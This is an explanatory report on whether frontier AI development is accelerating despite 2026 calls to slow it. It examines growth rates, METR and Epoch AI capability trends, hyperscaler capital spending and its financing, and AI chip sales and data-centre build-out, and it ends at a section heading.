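# Is AI development accelerating despite calls to slow it? The evidence from investment, compute and capabilities

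## What it means for AI development to accelerate

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, answering scientific questions and making images, whereas older software did one job. A few companies lead the field, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their models have improved quickly for years, but it is harder to establish whether the pace of improvement is rising.

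Since 2023, prominent researchers and executives have called for AI development to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on tools for deliberately pacing the whole industry. Fortune (2026) described the aim as being ready if slowing down ever becomes necessary. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and urged companies to slow frontier development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the appeal.

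To judge whether calls to slow AI development have worked, one must know how fast it was moving before and after them. But people who say AI is accelerating often mean different things.

### From money to models

Companies first earn, raise or borrow money, then spend much of it on servers, buildings and power equipment. Accountants class this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, because the things it buys last for years. Companies buy them to get compute, the computing work that trains and runs models. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and data centres supply them with power and cooling.

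Compute is then used for training. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are huge collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text and other material through the network, which predicts what comes next. After each wrong guess, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been better. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts. The result is a base model that has a broad stock of information but no particular skill at being useful.

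Later stages of training develop the model's skills. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model a task, scores its output and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Human judges can provide the scores. In mathematics and programming, software can also do so by checking whether an answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. This automatic scoring lets a model practise on a vast number of problems without anyone reading the results.

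Training of this kind helped produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, writing out intermediate steps and sometimes dropping one approach for another. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which the research organisation Epoch AI dates to September 2024. Reasoning models need extra compute in training, to learn to reason well, and each time they answer a question. A company can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer.

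Capabilities, the things a model can do, come at the end of the chain and feed back to its start in two ways. First, better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more compute. Second, AI companies use their models to write training code, help design hardware and generate training data for the next models. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Some observers expect this to lead to fully automated AI research and then a rapid rise in capabilities, while others see AI as one more software tool.

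### Growth, bigger steps and acceleration

"AI is accelerating" may mean that some quantity is growing, that it grows by more each year than the year before, or that its growth rate, the multiple by which it increases in a year, is rising. Strictly, acceleration is a rise in the rate of growth on a stated scale. The four invented series below all start at 10.

| Series | Values, years 0 to 4 | Added each year | Yearly multiple |
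|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 |
| Widening steps | 10, 20, 35, 55, 80 | 10, 15, 20, 25 | 2.0, 1.75, 1.57, 1.45 |
| Steady doubling | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Rising growth rate | 10, 20, 50, 150, 525 | 10, 30, 100, 375 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 |

These series look the same after one year. In the series with widening steps, each year's increase is a record, yet the growth rate falls from 100% to 45%. Steady doubling looks more dramatic, but its growth rate stays constant. Only the series in the bottom row accelerates, because its growth rate rises.

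The most convenient measure of exponential growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. The yearly multiple is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of seven months gives 2 to the power 1.71, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. A doubling time of four months gives three doublings, or 8 times a year. After three years the slower quantity has grown about 35-fold and the faster one 512-fold, but neither is accelerating, because each has kept the same doubling time. Growth accelerates when the doubling time shortens, for example from seven months to four.

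The two figures are close to real ones. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 131 days when measured from 2023.

A trend break is the date when a series switches from one slope to another. If a doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024 and then stayed at four, the series accelerated in 2024 and has not accelerated since, so the answer to "has AI sped up?" is yes, but the answer to "is AI speeding up now?" is no. A one-off jump raises the whole line without changing its slope, though for a few months it can look just like faster growth.

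A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that doubles each year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows fivefold each year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 25, 65 and then 205, so its yearly multiple rises from 2.3 to 2.6 to 3.2. This happens because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, and the effect fades once it makes up most of it. Something like this may be happening in the AI industry. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes an apparent acceleration in frontier AI revenue to Anthropic, and thinks the company's growth might slow to the field's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

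Sustained acceleration is a much stronger claim than a trend break. If each doubling took half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on), infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the curve behind talk of a technological "singularity". A physical process might follow this curve for a while, but it could not follow it to the end.

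Feedback alone does not make a growth rate rise. A savings account has feedback, since the interest earns interest, but it grows at a constant percentage rate. For growth to accelerate, the interest rate would have to rise with the balance. In AI, the equivalent would be models that speed up research by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The scale of the chart

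A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart 30 centimetres high with a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the point for year five sits less than one centimetre above the bottom, year nine is halfway up and year ten is at the top. The quantity seems to barely change for years and then explode. If the chart ends at year eight and is stretched to the same height, the explosion seems to come in year eight, because steady doubling on a linear scale always appears to take off in the last couple of years shown.

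On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so every doubling takes up the same distance. A series that doubles at regular intervals therefore appears as a straight line.

If the series instead doubles each year until year six and quadruples each year after that, it reaches 1,024 in year eight. On the linear chart, this curve also stays near the bottom and rises steeply at the end, so it is very hard to tell from the first by eye. On the logarithmic chart, the line climbs three centimetres a year for six years and then six centimetres a year, with a visible bend at the trend break.

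Acceleration is easier to measure in investment and compute, which have natural units (dollars and FLOP), than in capabilities, which don't. Most measures of capabilities come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% on a test is as large an improvement as going from 80% to 90%. A benchmark can usually rank two models, but the size of the gap between them depends on which questions the designers included. Stretching the axis in the right way also turns any steadily rising series into a straight line, so whether a chart shows capabilities accelerating depends on the scale used.

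Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) chooses a scale for each metric and then looks for departures from a straight line, which counts as no acceleration. On Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a straight line means the same number of points gained each year. For METR's task lengths, Epoch takes logarithms first, so a straight line means exponential growth in minutes. An exponential curve on that logarithmic scale would mean that the exponent itself was growing exponentially, with task lengths going from 2 minutes to 4, 16 and then 256.

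Epoch then fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checks how well each one predicts the models that came later. The curves include a single straight line, lines with a break and a hyperbola. This is a sensible test because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict later results poorly. Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up on most of its measures, but several of the upward-bending curves predicted about equally well, so it could not pin down a precise growth rate.

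*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, fits METR's data with an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and later flattens towards a ceiling. In this fit, the curve has already passed its inflection point, where yearly gains stop growing and start to shrink. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, though the fall is too small to notice at first. The ceiling's height is hard to estimate from data below it, so a few strong new models could move the estimated inflection point a long way. The paper is better evidence that the curve's shape is uncertain than that progress is about to flatten.

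### Inputs and outputs

Money, chips and compute are inputs to AI development, and capabilities are the output. Inputs are easier to count, but they are an unreliable measure of capabilities because either can grow without a proportional increase in the other.

Scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's performance, partly explain why budgets can soar while results improve in a straight line. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, ten times more training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. The next improvement of that size then takes ten times more again. On a scale where those improvements count as equal, compute has to grow exponentially for capabilities to rise linearly. However, these laws are patterns in past data and could fail at sizes nobody has tried.

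Inputs can also accelerate without producing much better models. Spending can rise because chips have become more expensive, and Todd sees signs that compute prices might be rising. A company may use its new data centres to serve more customers with existing models. Extra training may also work as expected and still disappoint. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

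Better methods can accelerate AI development even when compute grows at a constant rate. If compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far, the combined gain is twelvefold. If the algorithmic gain then doubles to sixfold while compute still grows fourfold, the combined gain rises to 24-fold. OpenAI's GPT-5 may illustrate the effect of better methods in a single model. It beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although Bengio and colleagues think it probably used less training compute.

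According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. But if it is roughly right, someone tracking only Anthropic's training compute would have missed the acceleration.

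A surge of investment may not affect AI models for years, because a chip factory usually takes three to five years to build and a pretraining run takes weeks or months once the chips are in place. A cut in investment would also take time to have an effect, because the plants and data centres already under construction would keep adding compute after funding for new ones had stopped.

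## Capital spending and how it is financed

Four US companies spend far more on data centres than any others: Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the enormous scale of their computing services. Their combined capital expenditure (capex) was just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was a record, but their capex had been growing quickly for years, so the 84% rise is an acceleration only if earlier growth was slower.

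The 2025 figures in the table below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and dividing them by its growth rates gives the figures for earlier years. For example, Alphabet's $91.5 billion in 2025 was 74% more than in 2024, so its 2024 figure is 91.5 ÷ 1.74, or about $53 billion. The retrospective has no 2024 growth rate for Amazon as a whole, so the series that starts in 2023 covers only the other three companies.

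| Capex, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| All four | – | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |
| Growth, all four | – | – | 66% | 73–78% |
| Growth without Amazon | – | 65% | 68% | 77–85% |

Excluding Amazon, capex grew 65% in 2024 and 68% in 2025, and it will grow about 81% in 2026 if the companies keep to their plans. The growth rate itself is rising, but only mildly, with the doubling time falling from about 17 months to 14.

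### Which companies sped up

The quarterly figures below combine company statements with growth rates from Fitzgerald's scoreboard and, for 2024, mostly from CFO Dive. Comparing the same quarter in successive years removes seasonal swings.

| Capex, $ billion | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth to Q3 2025 | Growth to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23 | 36 | 46 | 55 | 79 | 60% | 118% |
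| Alphabet | 13 | 24 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 83% | 114% |
| Microsoft | 20 | 35 | 32 | 41 | 45 | 75% | 30% |
| Meta | 9 | 19 | 20 | 31 | 35 | 111% | 80% |
| All four | 65 | 114 | 133 | 172 | 210 | 76% | 84% |

The group's capex growth rose from about 76% to 84%, but growth sped up only at Amazon and Alphabet. Alphabet's growth rose more gradually than Amazon's, with year-on-year rates of 83%, 95%, 107%, 100% and 114% over five quarters (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Amazon's 118% growth is due in large part to a single quarter, in which its capex rose by about $24 billion.

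Mixing definitions can easily reverse this result. Struta (2024) put the four companies' total for the third quarter of 2024 at $58.86 billion, apparently counting cash purchases but not leases. The 2025 figure of $114 billion includes leases. Comparing the two gives growth of 94%, which would make the 84% growth that followed look like a slowdown.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by extracting the same two items, cash purchases and new finance leases, from every company's regulatory filings. It adds Oracle to the four companies and fits a single exponential curve from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The curve grows 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. The latest figure of 84% is above that range, but the range is for average growth over two and a half years, and growth between two single quarters can easily fall outside it.

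If the trend held, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. The four companies' plans add up to $720–740 billion, so Oracle would have to spend $30–50 billion for the group to reach that total. On this evidence, spending in 2026 seems to be growing at about the same rate as it has since 2023, or perhaps slightly faster.

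The fourth quarter will probably not repeat the third quarter's jump. The four companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion of their planned spending for the last three months, about the same as they spent in the third quarter. Amazon had spent roughly $180 billion of its planned $220 billion. Unless it spends more than planned, its capex will fall by about half in the fourth quarter, which would mean that some of the third quarter's surge was spending that came early.

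### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Companies give investors a spending forecast, called guidance, and revise it during the year. Comparing early guidance with past spending tends to show a slowdown that later disappears. In January 2026, guidance for the four companies came to about $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, which did not forecast by calendar year at that point. That would have been growth of 54%, a clear slowdown from 2025, but by July the total was $720–745 billion. Wall Street analysts were further off. The Next Web (2026) reported that their consensus for the year's AI capex rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

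In October the four companies' combined spending forecast fell to $720–740 billion. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity. None of the four announced a cut intended to slow AI development.

For 2027, Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". That would be another record, but only 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 plans. To match the growth planned for 2026, they would have to spend about $1.28 trillion. Spending may exceed $1 trillion, given how far the companies raised their 2026 forecasts.

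### What the total includes and leaves out

Capex can include some assets that a company rents. A finance lease is so close to a purchase that accountants treat the asset as bought. The asset's full value enters capex when the lease begins, even though the company pays over many years. An operating lease is ordinary rent and is not counted in capex. Finance leases made up $29 billion of Microsoft's 2025 capex, about a quarter of the total. Alphabet reports only cash purchases, and Meta counts its repayments on existing leases instead of the value of new ones.

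What counts as capital spending can also change. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the building's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases will count as ordinary rent instead of capital spending. Microsoft (2026) told investors that the change lowered its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion in April to about $175 billion, with its investment plans otherwise unchanged. Adding back the $15 billion would raise the four companies' planned growth for 2026 by between three and four percentage points.

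Joint ventures can keep a data centre off its main user's books. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The other 80%, about $33 billion, comes from outside investors and does not enter Meta's capex. Meta still carries some risk, because it has guaranteed investors in the Louisiana project a return if it does not renew the lease.

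Some of the spending has little to do with AI. No company publishes the AI share of its capex, and the share is hardest to estimate for Amazon, which also has a retail business. Amazon's $220 billion plan covers robots and satellites as well as chips, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In 2025, about $38 billion of Amazon's capex went to activities outside its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

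Amazon's spending outside AWS explains part of the apparent acceleration in the third quarter of 2026. AWS spent $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, about twice what it had spent a year earlier, while spending on everything else rose from roughly $11 billion to $28 billion. Excluding the non-AWS spending from both years lowers the four companies' growth from 84% to about 77%. (Fitzgerald also puts AWS's share of the total at over 73%, which does not fit these amounts, but using that share gives about the same growth rate.) The same correction raises growth for 2025 from 66% to about 71%. So growth in the spending closest to AI probably did speed up, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

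### Correcting for higher prices

Higher component prices raise capital spending without adding capacity. In April, Microsoft said they accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend in 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions memory chips in particular and calculates that $190 billion would be 61% more than Microsoft spent the year before, which implies spending of $118 billion that year.

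Higher prices added $25 billion, or about 15%, to Microsoft's planned spending, bringing it to $190 billion. At the old prices, the same purchases would have cost $165 billion, an increase of 40% from $118 billion instead of 61%. Inflation therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent growth.

The other three companies may not have faced the same price increase, but a rise of about 8% across all four would be enough to cancel the acceleration. With Microsoft's reclassified leases put back, the midpoint of the 2026 plans is $745 billion, or 1.79 times the 2025 total, compared with a multiple of 1.66 in 2025, and 1.79 ÷ 1.66 is about 1.08. Microsoft's price increase was nearly twice that 8%. If all four paid 15% more, their purchases at constant prices would grow about 56%, so real growth would have slowed.

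This calculation assumes that prices did not rise in 2025, and it probably overstates the effect for Amazon, since memory prices do not affect what it spends on warehouses. It also measures components rather than computing work, and a new chip can cost more than the old one but still do more arithmetic per dollar. Even so, Microsoft's figure is large enough to make the faster growth in capital spending in 2026 weak evidence that the physical build-out is speeding up.

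### Commitments to buy

Companies also sign contracts for things they will receive and pay for later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. It had also agreed to $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. News stories sometimes compare figures like these with annual capex, which makes capex look small.

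Commitments and capex measure different things. Suppose a company signs a contract for $100 billion of chips, delivered in equal batches over five years. Its commitments rise by $100 billion the day it signs. Each year, as chips arrive, it records $20 billion of capex and its remaining commitments fall by the same amount. Adding the original commitment to the capex that follows would count the same chips twice.

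Some commitments never become capex. Alphabet's include electricity and video rights, which are running costs. Alphabet also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and parts for those go into inventory. A further $98.5 billion is guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, on which Alphabet pays only if someone else fails to pay.

Commitments are more useful as a sign of a company's plans. Alphabet's purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate, so it is planning on a long build-out. Commitments also make it harder to change course, though how much harder depends on each contract's cancellation terms.

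### Spending more cash than comes in

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with money from advertising, software and cloud services. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left from its operations after subtracting its cash capex. A year ago, the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was $209 billion. By September 2026 it had fallen to $62 billion, and more than half of the fall came in the latest quarter.

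Amazon had the largest shortfall. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the twelve months, 29% more than the year before, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, leaving free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Meta's was minus $2.12 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion, and the company expects it to stay positive through its financial year to June 2027 (AlphaSense, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*).

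A single quarter's free cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's would have been close to break-even, at about minus $0.7 billion, without the $5.2 billion it paid for a European fine and the $3.2 billion it added to inventory.

The shortfall fit a longer trend, though. Epoch AI found that cash capex at the five companies had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while cash from operations grew about 23%. It calculated that if both trends continued, total capex would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Its projected dates for individual companies were too late. It expected capex to exceed operating cash at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's turned negative the next quarter.

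The companies are raising the difference from investors. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, and it stopped buying back its stock. It has also issued a 100-year bond. Earlier, The Decoder reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon had sold bonds. Microsoft had used leases but had not yet borrowed in the debt markets for its build-out, though it said it would consider doing so if the terms were attractive.

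All of these companies are still profitable even though they are running out of cash, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. When a company buys a server with a useful life of six years, it pays the full price at once, but its accounts charge only a sixth of that price against profit each year. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation. About 65% of its infrastructure spending, or roughly $33 billion, went on servers and networking equipment. Spread over six years, the cost of that equipment will reduce profit by about $1.4 billion a quarter. Current profits therefore reflect only a small part of current spending.

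### Suppliers that fund their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they need, so the money they earn and raise pays for much of the construction. Epoch AI found that both have grown fast enough to expand their compute faster than the world's total supply is growing. Anthropic was approaching a stock market listing in November 2026. A listing would let it raise money from the public and require it to publish regular accounts like those that the hyperscalers' figures come from.

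Some of the developers' money comes from the companies that sell them compute. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on renting the cloud company's servers. The developer gets its compute and the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The arrangement succeeds if the developer later finds enough paying customers. Otherwise, the cloud company has in effect bought its own product and built data centres to supply it.

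Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Alphabet has a minority stake in a joint venture called Crux AI, and Google's $567.7 billion backlog of signed business includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. These investments also affect reported profits. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investments in Anthropic, which reflected a higher value for Anthropic and brought in no cash from customers.

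At least $217 billion, or nearly a third, of Microsoft's $678 billion contract backlog in June 2026 came from one developer, OpenAI. The total backlog had grown 84% in a year, from about $368 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had accounted for none of the earlier backlog, other customers' contracts could have grown to no more than about $461 billion, with OpenAI accounting for the rest.

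However, a backlog consists of future payments, and current revenue is much less concentrated. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies, so circular funding cannot explain most of it. The risk is greater for the data centres that Microsoft is building now to fulfil the OpenAI contracts.

### Whether the spending can continue

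The argument that capital spending will reach a financial limit starts from the fact that it is growing faster than revenue. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that the four companies' revenue grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while their capex grew by an average of 60%. Under their plans for 2026, the averages would be 15.5% and 80%.

Alphabet's capex, for example, rose from 23% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 40% a year later. If its capex kept growing 70% a year and its revenue 16%, capex would reach 59% of revenue after one more year, 87% after two and 127% after three. Lenders can cover the gap for a while, but no company can spend more on capex than it takes in as revenue indefinitely. Either capex growth has to slow within a few years or revenue growth has to rise a great deal.

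The size of the economy also limits how long capex can keep growing at this rate. At 72% growth a year, the four companies' capex would go from about $730 billion in 2026 to $3.7 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of current US GDP. Epoch AI describes a similar limit for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have so far grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Once they have most of it, they can keep up their pace only if the whole build-out accelerates, which Epoch thinks would take dramatic economic changes.

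Supporters of the spending reply that revenue growth is already rising where it matters, in cloud services. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 40% in the first quarter of 2026, 43% in the second and 48% in the third, and Microsoft expects 49–50% in the fourth. Growth at AWS rose from 37% to 39.3%, its fastest in nearly five years, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Cloud services are only part of each company's sales, so their growth has a limited effect on the 16% average, but they will pull it up as their share increases.

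Customers also seem to want more than the companies can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, as saying in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Executives have an interest in saying so, but Azure's revenue beat expectations in a quarter when some of its new capacity arrived late, which suggests its servers were not idle.

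AWS publishes enough data for a rough estimate of the return on its capital spending. Its operating profit was $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. That increase amounts to about $26 billion over a full year, after depreciation. AWS's capex in 2025 was $96.5 billion. If that spending produced all of the extra profit, its return is about 27% a year, which would be very good. Some of the profit surely came from older equipment and from businesses unrelated to AI, so the true figure is lower. AWS has since doubled its capex, and to earn the same return on the new spending it will have to add about twice as much profit.

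Investors are less sure than the executives. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) noted that market analysts could not yet connect AI spending with appreciable returns. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, cutting its market value by $500 billion, and Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet and Amazon had both missed revenue forecasts, and Google's search business had slowed, so the declines were not due to capital spending alone. But both companies now depend more on outside money, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Alphabet to raise cash by selling stock.

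In July an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood replied that most of its capital spending goes on processors with fairly short lead times, so it could order fewer of them, and that it could also delay putting up buildings. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said "all of us are reading this 1873 as the book to be read". He was referring to the financial panic of 1873, which followed a boom in railway building.

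Hood's answer is reasonable for Microsoft, where chips and other short-lived equipment made up about three-quarters of capex in the third quarter, but it is less reassuring for the industry as a whole. If every hyperscaler cut its chip orders at once, capex could drop sharply within a few quarters, and suppliers that had expanded to meet those orders would take the loss. Current evidence does not point to a drop in 2027, because cloud revenue is growing faster and the companies can still borrow. But it suggests that 70% growth can continue for only a few more years unless AI revenue grows far beyond its current level.

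## Chips, data centres and power

The hyperscalers' spending adds to the world's AI compute only once chips are installed in a finished building with a power supply. A delay to any one of these can leave the others idle.

### From an order to a working data centre

A buyer orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which has no factories of its own. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, which takes several months. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers then build the chips into racks and ship them.

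Installation time at CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, fell from about three months to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In crowded parts of the US grid, connecting a site that large can take longer than building it, so some developers install their own gas turbines.

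Companies run these steps in parallel, and the site can't open until the slowest one is finished. In October 2025 Microsoft had chips it could not use. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," Satya Nadella said, in a remark later quoted by the investor Tunguz. A warm shell is a building with working power and cooling.

### Counting the world's AI compute

Nobody publishes a total for the world's AI compute, so researchers estimate it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts from chip companies' revenue, their statements about shipments, and analyst and press reports. It divides the revenue from a chip by the chip's average price to estimate the number sold.

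Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, counts as one. Other chips count in proportion to their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they count as 1.3 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.5 million.

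Most of the other estimates are less precise, with intervals that span a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because Nvidia discloses the most, and the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. But if the count were off by the same proportion every year, such as a third too low, the growth rate would still be correct.

In the table below, the 2023 and 2024 rows are sums of quarterly estimates. The 2025 row is based on Epoch AI's estimate of that year's growth, and the 2026 row is based on the assumption that sales followed their recent trend.

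| Year | Compute sold, million H100-equivalents | Multiple of previous year | Total sold since 2022, million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | – | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 14 | 2.7 | about 21 |
| 2026, on trend | about 36 | 2.5 | about 57 |

The multiple for 2024 is too high, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only begin that year. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone rose 3.1-fold.

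In an October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100 chips. An earlier estimate that included 2023 put growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

The supply of new compute did not accelerate in 2025 or 2026. It grew much more slowly than in 2023, and at about the same rate as in 2024 or a little less. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a gap between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. The current rate is also close to an older one. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year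 since 2019.

Chip shipments can jump in a single quarter without annual growth speeding up. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 2.5 times the estimate of about 0.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, so growth over the year matched the trend.

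These figures count chips sold, some of which were not yet running. Epoch AI puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were operating by then, or about 12 million if they take two.

The delay between selling chips and putting them into operation lowers the growth rate of operating compute only if the delay is getting longer. If the total compute sold grew 2.7-fold in 2026 while the typical delay grew by three months, operating compute would have grown only about 2.1-fold. Nobody has measured the delay well enough to rule this out.

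### Watching the sites from above

Satellite images and building permits offer a partial check on the sales figures. The images show when buildings and cooling equipment appear, and permits can show how much power a site will use. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is mostly in places that are harder to find, so this method cannot give a world total on its own.

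The biggest sites are growing quickly. In August 2024 the largest held the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, and by June 2025 the largest held 300,000. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the growth in new compute worldwide, but it mainly means that companies are putting more of their chips in one place, which helps them train larger models.

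At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, so they still had plenty of room to increase their share. OpenAI's share was 10–15%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

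Even OpenAI's data centre growth may not be speeding up. Its data centres' power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. The company forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, slower than in the previous two years.

### Why compute grows faster than spending

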